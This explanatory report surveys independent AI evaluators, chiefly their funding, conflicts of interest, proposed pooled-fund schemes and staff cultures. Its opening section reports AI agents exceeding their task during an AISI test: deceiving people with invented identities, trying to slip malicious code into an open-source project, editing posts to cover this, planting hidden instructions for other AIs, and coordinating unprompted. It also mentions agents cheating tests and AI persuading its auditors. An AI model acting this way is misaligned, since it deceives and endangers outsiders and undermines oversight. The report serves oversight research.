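
Those proportions are a poor guide to how often the models would behave this way elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and the runs were not independent. The agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used its accounts and files. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had also started working together without being told to.

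In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent files to real people and planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to find. AISI found no evidence of harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only an alert person had prevented it.

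Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and it appears to have done so to complete its task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led agents to believe that they had to go beyond the task's intended scope to solve it. But agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. AISI also could not establish when the agent understood that its targets were real. An agent that believed the whole internet was part of the simulation would be less worrying than one that knew it was deceiving a real person.

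AISI accepted part of the blame. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test live. Staff shut everything down within an hour of the alarm, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. AISI has since promised live monitoring and tighter network controls, and said it intended to have METR review the incident independently.

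AISI had opened the connection itself and no agent tried to break into its other systems, so this was not an escape like the one at OpenAI. But the incident shows that an evaluator can endanger outsiders. Any institute, public or private, that receives the most capable models with their filters off needs correspondingly strong security.

### The persuasion study

AISI also studies how AI affects people, which requires large experiments with human participants. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026), a study with the University of Oxford, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Five of its eight authors work at the institute. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

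In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a text conversation with an AI model or a human persuader, and the participant rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. A middle group was made up of 87 of the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The elite debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. In a second experiment, 43 of them returned after two coaching sessions in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their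 place.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers estimated each persuader's effect separately, in case the averages hid a few people who matched the AI. They found no good evidence that any of the 275 human persuaders did. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

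The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying more information in the time available, rather than from any special skill at choosing words. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This result offers little reassurance, because nobody would impose such a limit on an AI system used in a real campaign.

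Text conversation suits AI better than the spoken contests debaters train in, so the result may not carry over to speech. The ratings came straight after the conversation, so they don't show how long a change of mind lasts. The last experiment measured behaviour, however, and AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

Hackenburg and colleagues note that a misaligned AI system could use persuasion on the people who audit it. An evaluator that questions a model about its own conduct, as Apollo does, therefore has reason to want other evidence too. The study extends earlier research by AISI. *How do AI models persuade?* describes that research, which involved experiments with 19 models and over 76,000 participants and was published in *Science*.

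### CAISI's change of remit

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. CAISI stayed at NIST when the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, but its purpose changed. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* describes the old institute's work as assessing AI risks, publishing safety benchmarks and running a consortium on responsible development. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a break with regulation, saying, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards."

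The new CAISI became industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI. It also had to compare American and foreign AI systems, look for hidden vulnerabilities in foreign ones, and represent US interests against what the administration considers burdensome foreign regulation. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, Oduro (2025) argues that these changes abandoned the old institute's commitment to work with academics and civil society. She adds that the old institute had already struggled to address bias and discrimination, and had turned a proposed working group on society and technology into one on safety and security.

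CAISI still evaluates whether AI could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and it still relies on voluntary agreements with developers. But in a March presentation, NIST (2026) gave CAISI five areas of focus. Three were about the adoption of American AI or competition with China, and the other two were secure deployment and protecting US AI from adversaries. An evaluator with that remit may test models rigorously and still have an interest in how American models compare.

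### CAISI's agreements and evaluations

In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for pre-deployment evaluations and joint research. According to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, these build on earlier partnerships that CAISI had renegotiated to follow Commerce Department directives. Voluntary agreements give CAISI access to companies' models, but a company can withdraw without breaking the law.

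CAISI doesn't need a developer's permission to test Chinese models with published weights, or to publish the results, because anyone can download and run them. NIST lists an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro from April 2026. CAISI later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. CAISI uses these evaluations to look for security problems and to help the government follow China's progress, which are both part of its remit.

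CAISI also works on evaluation methods. It has written about how agents cheat in tests, a problem METR and AISI face too. Under a March 2026 agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs an AI platform for federal employees, CAISI helps develop tests to run on AI products before agencies use them. GSA says the aim is to help agencies adopt AI faster and more securely.

In October 2026, the company Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark developed with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Most earlier benchmarks used openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to refuse without recognising subtler ones. Scale tested about 30 models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67%. Even when a model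 recognised that a question might be dangerous, it usually answered anyway. Scale keeps the questions private.

### CAISI after the White House Accord

In late September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* reported. CAISI soon became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The functions listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* closely match those of June 2025, so this second renaming seems to have changed little in its formal remit.

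CAISI's practical position was much less settled. The White House Accord, a voluntary document that six companies signed that same month, relies on outside auditors. The administration has not said how it will monitor the companies or what part CAISI should play. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked what role government testing has if the companies set up their own evaluations and hire outside evaluators.

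Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force, which will report directly to him and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. It has 120 days to make recommendations. Its subjects include cybersecurity, biosecurity and standards, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. CAISI's work overlaps with all three.

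CAISI also had trouble keeping its leaders. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the administration had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and that his replacement had resigned after a few months. The head of NIST was filling in. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report to it informally. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a report that three senior officials were to move to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director.

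A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, and CAISI might gain influence and money by being closer to the people who make decisions. Critics told AP that the White House could alter or suppress findings that the technology industry disliked. No one has produced an example, but one would be hard to detect because CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to AP. In August, Congress began asking why it had stopped. DualChem came out later, but Scale, not CAISI, published it.

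CAISI has a role in a voluntary federal framework for testing frontier models before deployment. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but it did not disclose the document, the measures or the start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret in September. Without seeing it, outsiders can't tell what it means for a model to have gone through federal testing.

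### The European AI Office

The European AI Office both evaluates models and enforces the law. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can use the Office to evaluate a model, either to check whether the developer complies with the Act or to investigate a serious risk that could spread across the EU. It can require access to the model, including its source code, and can fine a company that refuses.

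This power solves a problem that every other evaluator faces, but the Office has to give a reason for each request, and its evaluations must serve the purposes set out in the Act. It doesn't have a general right to test every model before release. Enforcement may also make companies more cautious about sharing early checkpoints, because the Office could use what it finds as evidence for a fine, whereas the risk with UK AISI is an embarrassing finding.

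A right of access is also of little use without people who can run the tests. The Office buys technical help from outside evaluators, and the Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* classes the Office's role in the joint tests by the international network of institutes as running tests that others designed. This is weak evidence about the Office's current abilities, because the joint tests took place before its enforcement powers began.

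### How public and private evaluators compare

The three public bodies have quite different strengths:

| | UK AISI | CAISI | European AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to compel access | No | No | Yes, to enforce the AI Act |
| Classified knowledge | Can draw on national security agencies | Works with defence and intelligence agencies, but leads unclassified evaluations | No national intelligence service of its own |
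| Standing in government | Advises ministers | Increasingly tied to the White House | Part of the Commission, which enforces the Act |
| Security from political change | Moderate | Weak | Stronger, because its powers are in law |
| Ability to get specialists | Has hired senior staff from frontier labs | Has lost staff and two directors | Buys help from outside |

Classified knowledge matters most in testing whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks. Someone who knows how hostile states attack networks, or which step in making a weapon is hardest, can design a more realistic test. METR and Apollo don't have the same routine access to this knowledge. They need it less for their main work, because studying a model's tendency to deceive its developer doesn't require classified information.

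A publicly funded institute may still have limited capacity. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Civil-service pay also makes it harder for public institutes to compete with frontier labs for staff, though UK AISI, which describes itself as a "startup in government", has recruited from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Political change has affected the institutes unevenly. UK AISI began under a Conservative government and continued under Labour, with a new name and a narrower remit. CAISI has had two new names in less than 18 months. Its position may change again, because Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers have promised more oversight of AI companies. METR and Apollo don't face this risk directly, but they have no guaranteed access or income either.

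*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* argues that an independent evaluator must be free to interpret and publish its findings, able to run and repeat its tests, and secure enough to continue over time. UK AISI does fairly well on all three, as long as the labs cooperate. CAISI's silence and changes of leadership leave it weak on freedom to interpret and publish and on long-term security, however good its technical staff are.

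These weaknesses are one reason to have private evaluators alongside public ones. Brundage and colleagues argue that using private auditors avoids relying entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and speed, and that auditors should be free of political as well as commercial influence. Private evaluators can also check the work of public ones. AISI turned to METR after its own test went wrong, because an institute investigating itself has much the same credibility problem as a lab investigating itself.

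## Who pays for independent evaluation?

UK AISI, which wants METR to review its failed test, is also one of METR's donors. METR doesn't say how much the institute gives, so outsiders can't judge whether the money matters. The same difficulty comes up across the field, because evaluators depend on philanthropists, governments, investors or the labs they assess, and some disclose much more about their funding than others.

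### METR

METR relies mainly on donations. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a TED initiative in which donors such as the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott jointly fund projects. In October 2024, the initiative committed about $38 million to Project Canary, a collaboration between METR and the policy research nonprofit RAND. According to RAND (2024), the project aimed to develop tools that every frontier lab could use to check its systems before release. About $17 million of the grant was for METR (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024).

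METR's contributions in 2024 totalled $13.6 million, according to a tax filing cited by CNBC (2026). That is less than METR's share of the Canary grant, so some of the grant must count towards later years. In August 2026, METR announced it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, more than five times its 2024 total. Donors may also spread these payments over several years, in which case METR's annual income has grown less than the comparison suggests.

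METR's named donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Others give through pooled funds or on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on catastrophic risks. METR also gets a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess loss-of-control risks.

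METR bans donations from frontier lab employees, including gifts that others make at their direction. The rule on its website doesn't mention outside investors in the labs, who also gain when a lab does well.

### Apollo Research

Apollo Research began with philanthropic money, including a grant from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*). Apollo operated under a fiscal sponsor, a nonprofit that handles money and legal matters for a new project.

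In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal commitment to a public purpose. The venture capital firm 50Y led its first investment round. Apollo named ten investors but did not say how much they invested. The new company bought the intellectual property it wanted from the nonprofit at a price set by an outside valuation firm, so the investors did not get charitable work for free. Philanthropy still pays for part of Apollo's governance work and research.

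Apollo's main reason for the change was "quickly growing market demand" for its research and evaluations, which it thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet. This suggests that some customers pay, but Apollo didn't say in the announcement whether the labs do, or how much, so readers of its findings can't tell what share of its income comes from the companies it tests.

Apollo also sells its monitoring software, Watcher. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) says that its monitoring research and product teams work closely together and that deployments of the product inform the research. Neither the update nor Apollo's January announcement gives revenue figures for Watcher. In January, Apollo said it would first seek customers "at the frontier of AI agent development or usage", which fits the labs whose models it tests. If one of those labs bought Watcher, Apollo would have a commercial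 reason to stay on good terms with it.

To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director" who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress. Apollo will add a second mission director if the board grows to six. For now, the other two directors can outvote Kokotajlo unless the company's rules give him a veto.

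### Public money and mixed funding

Donors promised METR about $70 million in six months, which is roughly seven times the $10 million CAISI receives each year and slightly less than UK AISI's annual budget. Both government institutes depend on their governments for income rather than on the labs.

Some organisations combine grants with paid work for the labs. Epoch AI, the research institute that built a benchmark with METR, lists both in *Funders*. It has run model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI, and it developed the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath with OpenAI. Epoch tries to charge labs at least as much as industry consultants would, so that its donors don't subsidise the labs. It prefers work it can publish, asks for full editorial independence over it, and promises to disclose sponsorship and data-access agreements.

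These rules cover the price and publication of each project, but Epoch still has an interest in winning the next one. Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, so it has a financial interest in the industry even when no lab is paying it. It discloses both the contracts and the investments, so readers can at least take them into account.

Coefficient Giving provided about $48 million of the roughly $50 million in listed donations to Epoch with stated amounts, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Losing this donor would probably hurt Epoch far more than losing any one lab.

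The same few funders support several organisations. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, raised over $30 million in commitments in 2025. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), its main supporters included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Epoch lists all three as donors, and METR lists Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

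Many of these donors give because they worry about what advanced AI could do. An evaluator that relies on them might hesitate to report that a danger is smaller than the donors think, or might neglect everyday harms that interest them less. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Uma Kalkar and colleagues consider ideological conflicts harder to identify and contain than financial ones, which can be managed through disclosure and recusal.

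A donor has less direct leverage than a lab because it doesn't usually control access to the model or decide whether a particular report will delay a release. METR also has many donors and can carry on if it loses one, though this protects it less if the donors share the same outlook. Epoch doesn't have this protection.

### The Accenture contract

Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the evaluation work inside Anthropic. The work includes testing safeguards and assessing whether models behave in line with human values. Anthropic said it was paying Accenture directly because the task was important and urgent, according to CNBC. It acknowledged that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and said that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources".

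Anthropic and Accenture announced a joint business group in December 2025 that helps Accenture's clients adopt AI across their businesses. In Anthropic's announcement, Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, promoted the combination of Claude with Accenture's knowledge of its clients' industries. Tom's Guide reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

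Accenture therefore has two reasons to avoid an embarrassing finding. Anthropic could end the evaluation contract, and bad publicity about Claude could make Accenture's Claude-based services harder to sell. The second reason would remain even if a foundation or a government paid for the evaluation. Accenture may still do careful work, and it has a reputation to protect, but outsiders cannot easily check whether these interests affected its conclusions.

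A group of evaluators published an open letter against arrangements of this kind. According to Tom's Guide, they argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the labs they assess. Evaluators without such ties have an interest in this advice, because they would be the obvious candidates for the work if labs followed it. But the argument has support in financial regulation, where the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has since 2002 barred auditors of US public companies from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

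Kalkar and colleagues draw the same lesson and would forbid evaluators from selling advice or remedies to a company they assess. Accenture would then have to choose between evaluating Anthropic and selling services with it. Apollo, a smaller organisation, might have to refuse to sell Watcher to any lab whose models it evaluates. The rule would also shrink the pool of evaluators at a time when labs say they need help quickly.

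Investors are another source of money. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how well models perform industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026. CNBC reported that it had grown from eight employees to about 30 that year. Investment can free a company from relying on the labs for a few years, but investors eventually want revenue, and the company's incentives then depend on who its customers are. A law firm that pays to find out which model makes the fewest errors wants an accurate answer, while a lab that pays for a test of its own model may prefer a flattering one.

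### How payment could bias a result

Payment can bias results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model's safety is a close call, and each of five evaluators has a 30% chance of approving it. If a lab could consult all five in private and publish only the result it liked best, its chance of getting an approval would rise from 30% to 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, assuming the evaluators judge independently. In practice a lab wouldn't need to commission five reports, because it could look at the evaluators' past work and hire the most lenient.

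A second pressure is that an evaluator may depend on a contract that the lab can decline to renew, and only a handful of other frontier labs could replace that business. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the evaluator's worry to CNBC as "Is my business going to dry up?" Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes government licensing of evaluators, expects evaluators who depend on the labs for revenue to have an incentive to start "rubber-stamping".

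A contract that forbids payment for favourable results, as SecureBio's does, removes only the most direct conflict of interest. The evaluator still gets the agreed fee for a harsh report, but it may not get another contract. Even without a threat, it can work out what the lab would prefer, and it might choose a narrower test, describe an ambiguous result more gently, or give up sooner when the lab refuses to hand over data.

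Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, list further ties, including bonuses linked to a lab's financial performance, shares in the lab, and the prospect of a job there. These can influence an evaluator's staff even when the organisation takes no money from labs.

### Evidence from finance

Credit rating agencies are the closest precedent for the problem of selection. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies to rate the securities they were selling. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another that would give it. Investors bought securities backed by risky mortgages because the ratings made them look very safe, and the ratings collapsed along with the housing market.

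The accounting firm Arthur Andersen is better evidence of what can happen when an auditor sells other services to its client. It audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than risk upsetting a valuable client. The worry about Accenture is similar, because its other business with Anthropic could be worth more to it than the evaluation.

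Both examples are famous because they ended in disaster, so we can't use them to estimate how often payment changes a finding. Other things also went wrong. Ratings can be inaccurate because analysts make bad assumptions about house prices, even if nobody is trying to please a bank. Koivula and Tlaie also cite broader research on financial auditing, which they summarise as finding that such incentives systematically tilt results in management's favour. Systematic comparisons are better evidence than scandals, but their results may not apply directly to AI.

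The effect could well be larger in AI. Accountants work to detailed standards, and an auditor who ignores them takes a risk. AI evaluators have no uniform rules, as NPR reported, and often have to judge which test to run or how alarming a result is. The more a conclusion depends on judgment, the more easily an evaluator can favour the customer without anyone noticing.

After Enron, Congress restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the public companies they audited, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors' work. US public companies still hire and pay their own auditors. Congress evidently judged that client payment was tolerable if somebody checked the auditor. AI evaluators have no such inspector yet, so Anthropic's contract with Accenture resembles auditing before these reforms more than auditing after them.

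Reputation gives evaluators some reason to be strict, since a lab that pays for credibility gets little from an evaluator known to approve everything. But this works only if outsiders eventually discover which approvals were wrong. They can see when a highly rated bond defaults, but a tendency that an evaluator missed in a model might go unnoticed for a long time, or show up only after the lab has replaced the model.

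Inspectors who bear the losses from accidents can be effective even when the companies they inspect fund them. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect boilers and insure them. Because it insured the boilers, the association had a good reason to inspect them strictly. It became the first of the TÜV inspection bodies, which Koivula and Tlaie offer as a model for AI. No AI evaluator is known to have a comparable liability if it misses a danger.

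### Free tokens and access

METR refuses money from the labs but isn't independent of them, because they give it free tokens to run their models. The Hugging Face investigation used $400,000 worth of these tokens, equal to about 3% of all the contributions METR received in 2024.

Some of this support is no more suspicious than a company opening its accounts to an auditor. A lab that wants METR to examine its model has to let METR run it, and charging for that access would be odd. But METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering, and this is closer to a donation because it saves METR from having to buy something.

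Tokens differ from cash in that METR can't use them to pay salaries, and giving them away probably costs a lab less than their market price. METR gets them from several competing companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. If one stopped providing them, METR could use its donations to buy access to that company's public models, or do some of its engineering with another company's models. A growing budget therefore makes METR less dependent on free tokens.

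METR still depends on labs for access to unreleased models and internal records, which donations can't buy. A lab that dislikes a report can decline to invite METR back, and a paid contractor faces almost the same threat. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack admitted that this worried them.

Even when a lab doesn't pay METR, it can have some influence over what METR publishes. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, focusing on whether the model could accelerate AI research. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. Final approval is an important protection, but an evaluator that hopes to work with the lab again may still accept softer wording.

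Depending on a lab for access has different consequences from depending on it for income. If a lab withdraws access from METR, METR loses part of its research programme but keeps its staff and its income from donors, and it can spend the time testing other labs' models. A contractor that loses its main customer may have to lay off staff. METR can therefore more easily publish something a lab won't welcome, and it has done so more than once, for example when it criticised Anthropic's report on automated AI research.

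### Who else could pay

Other industries have tried several ways to make companies pay for oversight without controlling it. Kalkar and colleagues collect precedents, among them these:

| Scheme | Who pays | Who controls the review |
|---|---|---|
| PCAOB, which oversees US auditors | Public companies and broker-dealers, through a compulsory fee | The board inspects auditors, but companies choose their own auditor |
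| Skilled-person reviews in UK finance | The firm under review | The regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer |
| US drug approval | Drug companies, through fees required since 1992 | A government agency reviews the results of the companies' trials |
| Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content | Meta, through an irrevocable trust that started with $130 million | The trust holds the members' contracts, and its trustees must agree before one ends early |
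| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The US government and vehicle manufacturers | Research and review committees that are independent of the sponsors |

Kalkar and colleagues propose combining a compulsory fee with a fund that assigns a private evaluator to each company, which none of these schemes does. The evaluators would be independent verification organisations (IVOs), licensed by a government or another authorised body to check AI systems. Suppose a lab owes a fee of $10 million for a new family of models. The sums in this example are invented, but the steps follow the proposal.

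1. A law requires the lab to pay before the evaluation starts. A public body has approved the scale of fees, which depends on the expected amount of work, the complexity of the assessment and the size of the company.
2. The $10 million goes to a fund administrator that neither the labs nor the evaluators help to govern. It sets aside $6 million for the evaluation itself. The rest goes to a reserve for repeat tests and incidents, grants for shared methods and new evaluators, public reporting, and the costs of running the fund.
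3. Licensed evaluators bid for the work by submitting a plan of their tests. An independent committee rejects any bid that falls short on expertise, staffing or security, and only then compares prices. If several evaluators qualify, it may rotate the work among them.
4. The lab can object to the chosen evaluator if it can document a conflict of interest or a missing qualification. It can't pick a replacement.
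5. The administrator pays the evaluator $2 million when it has collected its data, $2 million when its evidence is ready for inspection, and $2 million when it submits the final assessment. It checks that certified staff did the work and followed the plan, or justified any changes. It doesn't see the findings, and the evaluator earns the same whether it finds many problems or none.
6. The evaluator sends its findings to the lab and to the body that licenses evaluators. If there are documented grounds for doubt, the reserve pays for another team to repeat the work. Neither the lab nor the first evaluator can veto this.

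The lab would pay for the evaluation, but it couldn't choose a lenient evaluator or threaten not to renew the contract. The committee would decide the evaluator's next assignment, taking earlier quality reviews into account. In the example of the five evaluators, the chance of approval would return to about 30%.

### Weak points of a pooled fund

The scheme needs a law to make the labs pay, and most of its institutions don't exist. Somebody would have to create the fund administrator and the licensing body, and find organisations able to certify individual evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues accept this and want to phase in requirements as the methods improve. Until then, labs will continue to choose their own evaluators.

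The labs could set up a voluntary pool much sooner, and Anthropic has already endorsed pooled funding in principle. But even an irrevocable trust eventually runs out of money. Meta's Oversight Board depends on top-ups from Meta, so its trustees can protect individual members but can't guarantee the board will continue. A voluntary AI fund would have the same problem, and a lab that disliked the fund's work could stop contributing.

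A compulsory fund would still draw most of its money from a few very rich companies. None of them could dismiss an evaluator, but together they could lobby for lower fees or weaker rules. Requiring public approval of fees, as proposed, would expose the fund to this lobbying and could also expose it to politics. CAISI's recent history suggests how quickly a public body's position can change.

Paying evaluators to follow a plan also has a drawback, because they often learn what to look for only after they have started. The Hugging Face investigation, for example, grew from two days to six. Under the proposed scheme, an evaluator could change its plan if it documented the reasons, but it might prefer to finish the agreed tests and collect the money. The reserve could pay for follow-up work, but only if someone recognised the need for it.

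Rotation requires several organisations that can do the same job. If only one team can run a convincing test for scheming, the committee has no real choice. That team would also have little to fear from a poor result in a quality review, unless the fund's grants had helped a competitor to develop.

A pooled fund also doesn't give the evaluator access to a lab's models or records. Kalkar and colleagues propose a separate arbitration authority for disputes over access, because a lab that can't choose its evaluator may still try to withhold a checkpoint or delay handing over its records. They would also let an evaluator report insufficient evidence as a finding, so that a lab couldn't get a clean result by withholding what the evaluator needed.

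A government could get part of the benefit without a fund by adopting the UK system for financial firms, where the regulator can appoint a reviewer and make the firm pay. This would stop a lab from choosing a lenient evaluator, as long as the lab never made the appointment itself. It would need far fewer new institutions than a fund, but the lab would still pay the evaluator, which might hope to sell it other services later. The regulator would therefore also need a rule limiting those services, like the one US auditors have followed since Enron.

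## How do the staff come to share an understanding of their goals?

Which dangers an evaluator looks for, and how strong the evidence must be before its staff raise an alarm, depend on what the staff think their work is for. Rules about money don't settle these decisions. Most public evidence about how staff see their work comes from the organisations' own mission statements, policies and recruiting material, which they write partly to attract staff and donors, so it is a better guide to what they want to be than to how they behave.

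### The stated missions

METR wants to publish evidence about AI systems' abilities, their risks and the measures against those risks, "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes". METR argues that people could lose control of AI even though most don't want to, because decision-makers might not see the danger coming, or some might see it and fail to coordinate. Events could also move too fast for anyone to respond once the danger was obvious. METR therefore tries to supply early warnings and ways to verify what the labs are doing, and relies on others to act on them.

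Apollo Research aims to reduce risk more directly. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it says it hopes its research and tools will help stop people from building AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. A developer can use a tool to reduce a risk even if no government or newspaper takes notice. UK AISI works mainly by advising governments. CAISI works through measurement, voluntary standards and agreements with industry, and its remit includes American competitiveness as well as security.

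If all four found that a new model could plan an attack on a water company, METR would have the most reason to publish the evidence. UK AISI could brief ministers and the National Cyber Security Centre in private and consider that a success. Apollo would be most interested if the model had hidden its plans from its developer, and might build a monitor to catch it doing so. CAISI could take the problem to the developer and to federal agencies, then write guidance on testing for it.

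METR and Apollo both mention catastrophe in their missions, while the two government institutes define theirs more broadly. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is far-fetched could comfortably work on cybersecurity at CAISI, but probably wouldn't apply to METR because they would reject part of its purpose.

### How a small team reaches agreement

Some agreement therefore exists before anyone is hired, and the way evaluators find candidates can strengthen it. According to METR's *Privacy Notice*, its team may keep notes on prospective hires it finds through professional profiles, published research or referrals. METR also keeps applicants' details indefinitely to consider them for later roles. Referrals save a small organisation time, but people tend to recommend those they know, who often read the same work and worry about the same things.

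People who know METR well disagree about how much of its staff came from AI safety circles, partly because they differ on whether to count someone who has followed the field for years and has many friends in it but has never held a full-time safety job. METR has also hired from further outside the field. Rajiv Dattani, its former chief operating officer, had been a partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, where his clients included financial companies, according to METR's *Rajiv Dattani*.

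UK AISI began with a wider mix of people. In its first 11 weeks, it recruited professors from Oxford and Cambridge and an advisory board of experts in national security and machine learning. It then hired leaders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Humane Intelligence, which focuses more on AI's everyday harms. AISI now describes its team as "close-knit and driven". Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, wrote an essay in 2024 on why he had joined and why other technical people should too. Applicants can learn from essays like this what the work is for before they arrive, and those who disagree can decide not to join.

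Staff rely more on a written strategy as an organisation grows, because the founders can't explain their reasoning to everyone in person. METR publishes its argument about loss of control and revises it. For example, it removed finding and fixing new security flaws from a list of things AI would probably be able to do one day, because AI can now do this. AISI published a research agenda in May 2025 that set out its priorities and the risks it considered most pressing.

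These documents contain a threat model, an account of how a particular harm could come about. METR's Frontier Risk Report, for example, examined whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to run without permission. A new researcher who adopts that framework knows which experiments would matter. Work trials, in which a candidate does real tasks with the team, can have a similar effect, because the team sees whether the candidate makes the same judgments about what matters.

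Review by colleagues should catch mistakes that a shared framework encourages. Apollo says it fosters peer review and invites diverse views to avoid blind spots, but this is a statement of intent, and Apollo gives no figures on how often a review changes a result. Confidentiality also limits what colleagues can check. METR sorts information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed", which cover unreleased models, relationships with labs, policy work and funding. Apollo starts every new project at its highest level of secrecy, and staff have to justify lowering it. So two people at either organisation may agree about its goals but know quite different things about a lab.

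Staff who share goals can still make different predictions. METR noted some internal disagreement in its November study of AI research at Anthropic, Chan and Huamani reported for AP in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The result may have surprised the staff too. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones). METR's Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year; the study's estimate was close to 2. This is one commentator's account, but it counts against the idea that METR's researchers simply find what they already believe.

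### What agreement makes easier

A team that agrees on its purpose can act quickly. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had only six days, and would have done much less if they had first had to argue about whether it mattered that agents were working together.

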